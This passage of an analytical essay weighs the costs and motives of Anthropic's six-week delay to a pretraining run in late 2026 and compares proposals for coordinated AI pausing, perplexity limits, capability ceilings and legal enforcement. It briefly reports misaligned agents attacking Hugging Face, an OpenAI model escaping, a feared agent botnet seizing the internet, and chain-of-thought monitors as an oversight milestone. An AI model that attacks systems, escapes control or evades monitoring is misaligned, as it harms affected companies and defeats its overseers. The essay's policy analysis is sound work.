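### Grounds for the delay

Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had led to the delay. Anthropic had no ambiguous test results for the postponed model either, because the model did not exist yet. The company based its case on what other models had done and how fast the technology was moving.

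Amodei (2026) had made that case in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He urged every frontier developer to act as if the attack had been its own.

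An outside review by METR later supported his first argument. METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

These grounds are stronger than the general worry that led Anthropic to hold back its first Claude in 2022, because by late 2026 agents had attacked real companies. But they are weaker than OpenAI's grounds in September 2026, when one of its own models had just escaped. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number means little unless we know how serious the issues were, since an automated scan of a large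 company can produce thousands of trivial ones.

Anthropic's policy probably did not require the delay. Since February, the company had promised to delay only if it had a significant lead or its rivals were demonstrably careful, and Amodei wrote in November that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the delay was costly, it is good evidence of caution, because neither an accident nor a rule forced it.

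### The price of six weeks

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He also put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, and six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that. METR's finding makes the loss look larger. If Anthropic now makes progress twice as fast as in 2025, six weeks without any research would set it back as much as twelve weeks would have then.

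Anthropic delayed one large training run but continued its research, and what it learns from smaller experiments in the meantime may make that run better. The teams that lost people to security work are worse off, though that work also protects an asset that competitors would like to steal.

The method used earlier for Claude Mythos Preview gives a rough estimate of the cost in dollars. Anthropic reported a run rate of $47 billion in May, which is about $5.4 billion every six weeks. If the next model would add 10% to revenue, a six-week delay costs about $540 million, or $270 million if running the model takes half of revenue. Smaller experiments that recovered a third of the delay would reduce the $540 million to $360 million. The true figures are probably higher because Anthropic had been growing quickly since May. They are still in the same range as the $690 million estimated for the nine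 weeks in which Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the public market, and far below the $5 billion cost of the halt in the worked example.

The pause in new releases could cost more than the delay in pretraining. Withholding a finished model loses sales immediately, whereas delaying pretraining reduces sales only months later, when the model would have been ready. On the same assumptions, each week of the pause costs about $90 million. Anthropic followed the same logic in April, when it kept Mythos Preview from the public until its filters were ready. However, Anthropic had updated its main products only three weeks before Amodei's essay, so it had new models to sell during the pause.

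Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, and said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents compiled by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Coding is central to Anthropic's business, and customers who wanted the strongest coding model could now choose Google's. The six-week delay was therefore more costly for Anthropic than it would have been for a company with a comfortable lead. Under the decision rule, this competition is also a reason to expect less benefit from the delay, because Google's models would reach the public either way.

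The 14-day wait would set developers back less. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests it in a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, waiting 14 days after each new AI model delayed superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, by 37 days in total. Researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse, so the wait also does little to slow AI down.

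Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word that it would otherwise have begun pretraining in November. Large training runs often start late for technical reasons, and the new computing systems for protecting the weights may not have been ready. A company in that position could describe an ordinary delay as caution. Anthropic has given staff from METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture what it calls "employee-like access", and they could use it to check the original schedule.

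### The rise in the share price

Anthropic's shares rose $14.57, or 15.9%, on the day of the announcement and closed at $106.45. If investors were rewarding the delay, it cost shareholders nothing, and Anthropic's caution would look more like good marketing than sacrifice.

The share price is poor evidence for that conclusion. Anthropic's stock had swung widely since its first day of trading, when the company's value reached $2 trillion before later settling at around $1.3 trillion. In the week before the essay, the shares fell below $83, the price at which Anthropic had first sold them, but they had already recovered to about $92 by the last close before the announcement. Scripps News also pointed to a sell-off in AI shares that had pulled the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at least 10% below its peak. After a sell-off, shares can rise sharply without any news about a particular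 company.

The size of the rise is another reason for doubt. At a company value of $1.3 trillion, the rise was worth roughly $180 billion, more than 300 times the estimated $540 million in revenue lost to the delay. That loss would be about 0.04% of the company's value, far too little to notice in a stock this volatile. Investors who did react to the essay may have been thinking about something else, such as how powerful the next model would be or whether new laws would favor Anthropic. The rise does show that announcing a six-week delay did not visibly panic shareholders.

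### The race to the top

Amodei has his own argument for why caution may be worthwhile, which he calls the "race to the top". When one company shows that a responsible practice is possible, competition for staff, customers and good publicity pushes other companies to copy it. In recruitment, for example, he asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

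The argument makes Anthropic's sacrifices harder to interpret. Amodei also writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Both claims can be true, but the more staff and customers a safeguard attracts, the lower its net cost. In the decision rule, *C* is the cost after subtracting these gains. If a delay costs $540 million in sales but helps Anthropic hire researchers worth $200 million to it, the company has given up $340 million. The gains from a cheap safeguard could exceed its cost, in which case even a company that cared nothing about outsiders would adopt it.

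Caution does not always attract customers. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute with the company over military use of its models, according to The Next Web's timeline of Anthropic's year.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, likes the recruitment story but doubts that it is strong evidence. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may name a safety practice because they think the company wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. His larger objection is that Anthropic draws others into two races, one toward safer practices and one toward superintelligence. The first does not make up for the second if even the best available practices are inadequate, as he believes. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can lead by example without having the best model, which weakens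 the case for staying at the front.

Mowshowitz says Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing when it hurt the company in the short term, and sometimes has not. That description fits the decisions of 2026 better than either Amodei's account or the view that the company's caution is only advertising.

### The charge of shutting out competitors

Other critics believe that Anthropic wants the law to hold back its competitors. In 2025, Big Technology had already reported that some people in the industry saw Amodei as a "doomer" who wanted to control AI and shut out the competition. After the November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said that rules written for companies with many lawyers would let established companies keep newcomers out. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) alleges that the auditors and evaluators in Amodei's plan would come from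 organizations with financial or personal ties to Anthropic.

The complaint about auditors deserves an answer because AI safety is a small field, and many of its organizations share funders and former colleagues. Amodei's proposal would have government agencies do the testing or license others to do it, which helps only if the government checks for such ties. The complaint about small companies is weaker. Lawfare notes that Amodei cites California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which apply only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups reply that these exemptions do not spare them the burden of compliance in practice.

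Neither complaint explains the delay. A company that wanted to keep its rivals down would be unlikely to start by giving them six weeks. But the delay could help Anthropic win support for a law that binds everyone. The timing was good because Democrats had just won a majority in the House of Representatives, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said that AI regulation would be a top priority.

### Why acting together is cheaper

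A company that delays alone loses sales until its model arrives and may also lose customers to rivals who kept going. If all companies delay by the same amount, their models arrive later but in the same order, so they avoid most of the loss of customers to rivals. A shared delay also reduces the danger more, because no rival releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

Both changes lower the probability of danger needed to make a halt worthwhile. In the worked example, a lone halt that removed only a tenth of the remaining loss was worthwhile only if danger was certain, while a joint halt was worthwhile if the probability of danger was above 4%. A company that refuses to stop alone but asks for a binding agreement may therefore be sincere.

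Amodei made this argument in September, when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage. He calls a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first, because the benefits of AI are great, and because he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first reason would disappear if China joined the pause. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. Amodei's stated reasons imply that he would oppose a long pause even if it put Anthropic at no disadvantage.

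Some critics reject the whole comparison. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its competitors do. He supports "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). SURA's success depends on whether the awareness would lead governments or rivals to act, because the other companies would not stop just because one did.

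### Proposals for a joint slowdown

The most detailed plan for a joint pause dates from 2023, when the developers were only beginning to write safety frameworks. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers test every frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models, restricts access to any already on sale and publishes no related research. Other developers then receive a warning and do the same. They all resume once they have studied the danger and put adequate safeguards in place.

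Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to enforce this: public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, or a law. They recommend that companies make a pause less expensive by planning other uses for their computers and not promising release dates. But they want a high threshold for a measure this disruptive and do not specify it, so an inconclusive test result might not trigger a pause.

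In July 2026, employees of AI companies gave the idea a milder name in an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. The companies soon adopted the term, although Axios said that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

Amodei's September essay also distinguished pacing from halting. It proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed only to the first step, the least expensive of the three. Even that has proved difficult, according to Mowshowitz, who writes that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

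In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace for frontier development. A government agency could block a model's training as well as its release. To slow frontier development, he considered limiting the computing power that companies devote to AI research, but preferred to block models above certain capability thresholds until their safeguards had caught up. That rule would give companies a commercial reason to improve their safeguards, because doing so would let them move ahead sooner.

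Amodei suggests a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model may help build its successors. The proposed wait is four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted on its own, which is roughly what one would expect if competition limits what a company will do alone.

Critics consider both periods too short. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control, so six waits of 14 days would delay that point by at most 84 days. Gould and Bostock found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days. In September, Amodei had hoped that pacing might add a year or two. The 126-day estimate depends on one model of AI progress, but it would have to be nearly three times too low for the wait to add even a year. The agency's power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than its initial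 length.

OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a limit of another kind on November 22. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, wants developers to compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For a text of *N* tokens, the logarithm of perplexity is

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower value means better predictions. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a typical probability of 37% and GPT-4 one of 40%.

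These small improvements came with large changes in what the models could do. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its models for more than a year. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

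Pachocki therefore proposes common limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. The limits would apply without any proof of danger, so they avoid the problem that Anthropic's thresholds had with ambiguous evidence. They could also be very expensive, since nobody knows how long it would take to reach the milestone. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had agreed to the idea.

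Perplexity has weaknesses as a legal or contractual limit. Developers use different test data and divide text into tokens differently, so their scores are not directly comparable. It also covers only pretraining. Thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress in between came from later stages of training, so a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of it. Pachocki acknowledges several of these problems and wants to combine perplexity with other measurements. OpenAI did give something up by making the proposal, because competitors can learn from the figures it published how far it has progressed.

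On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, says these limits would evolve, alongside shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models. Depending on where it was set, a ceiling on capability could cost a developer far more than a delay, since the developer might never be allowed to sell the most powerful model it could build.

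*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

| Proposal | What sets it off | What developers would do | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | A model fails tests for dangerous capabilities | Pause work on all similar models until safeguards are in place | The public, a contract, a shared auditor or the law |
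| Amodei, September 2026 | Capabilities improve faster than safety | Follow common standards and limits on the rate of progress | Companies with government support, then governments |
| Amodei, November 2026 | A much more capable model, or one above a threshold without matching safeguards | Wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build successors; hold back training or release | A government agency |
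| Pachocki, November 2026 | Models reach an agreed level of perplexity and other measures | Go no further until monitoring reaches a milestone | Developers, by agreement |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | AI's capabilities approach a limit set relative to people's | Stay within the limit as it evolves | Shared standards |
| Casar and Sanders, 2026 | AI would be superintelligent | Never build it | The law |

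### What existing law can compel

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell, and a joint pause could look like one even if its purpose is safety. Alaga and Schuett consider this a central obstacle to voluntary agreements. They suggest that developers could avoid some of the problem by reporting dangers to a shared auditor or industry body instead of to each other. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support.

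The US government has already forced one expensive measure on a developer. Its export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models in June. Such controls govern who may receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to stopping a training run inside the United States. However, they could slow a company's research considerably by excluding its foreign employees. Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but it is voluntary.

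The AI Act allows the European Commission to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses a systemic risk, and to fine the developer if it refuses. This power covers models on the European market, not training elsewhere. Courts can also make a company pay for harm caused by its carelessness, though they cannot collect more than the company is worth. Amodei wants to keep this liability even if Congress passes a safety law, and wants states to remain free to adopt rules stricter than federal ones.

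Under Senate Bill 53, California could in principle enforce OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model that lacks adequate safeguards. But the law lets developers choose what they promise, so a developer that expects enforcement has a reason to leave out any promise to halt development. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which may make the policy's more ambitious commitments unenforceable under the law.
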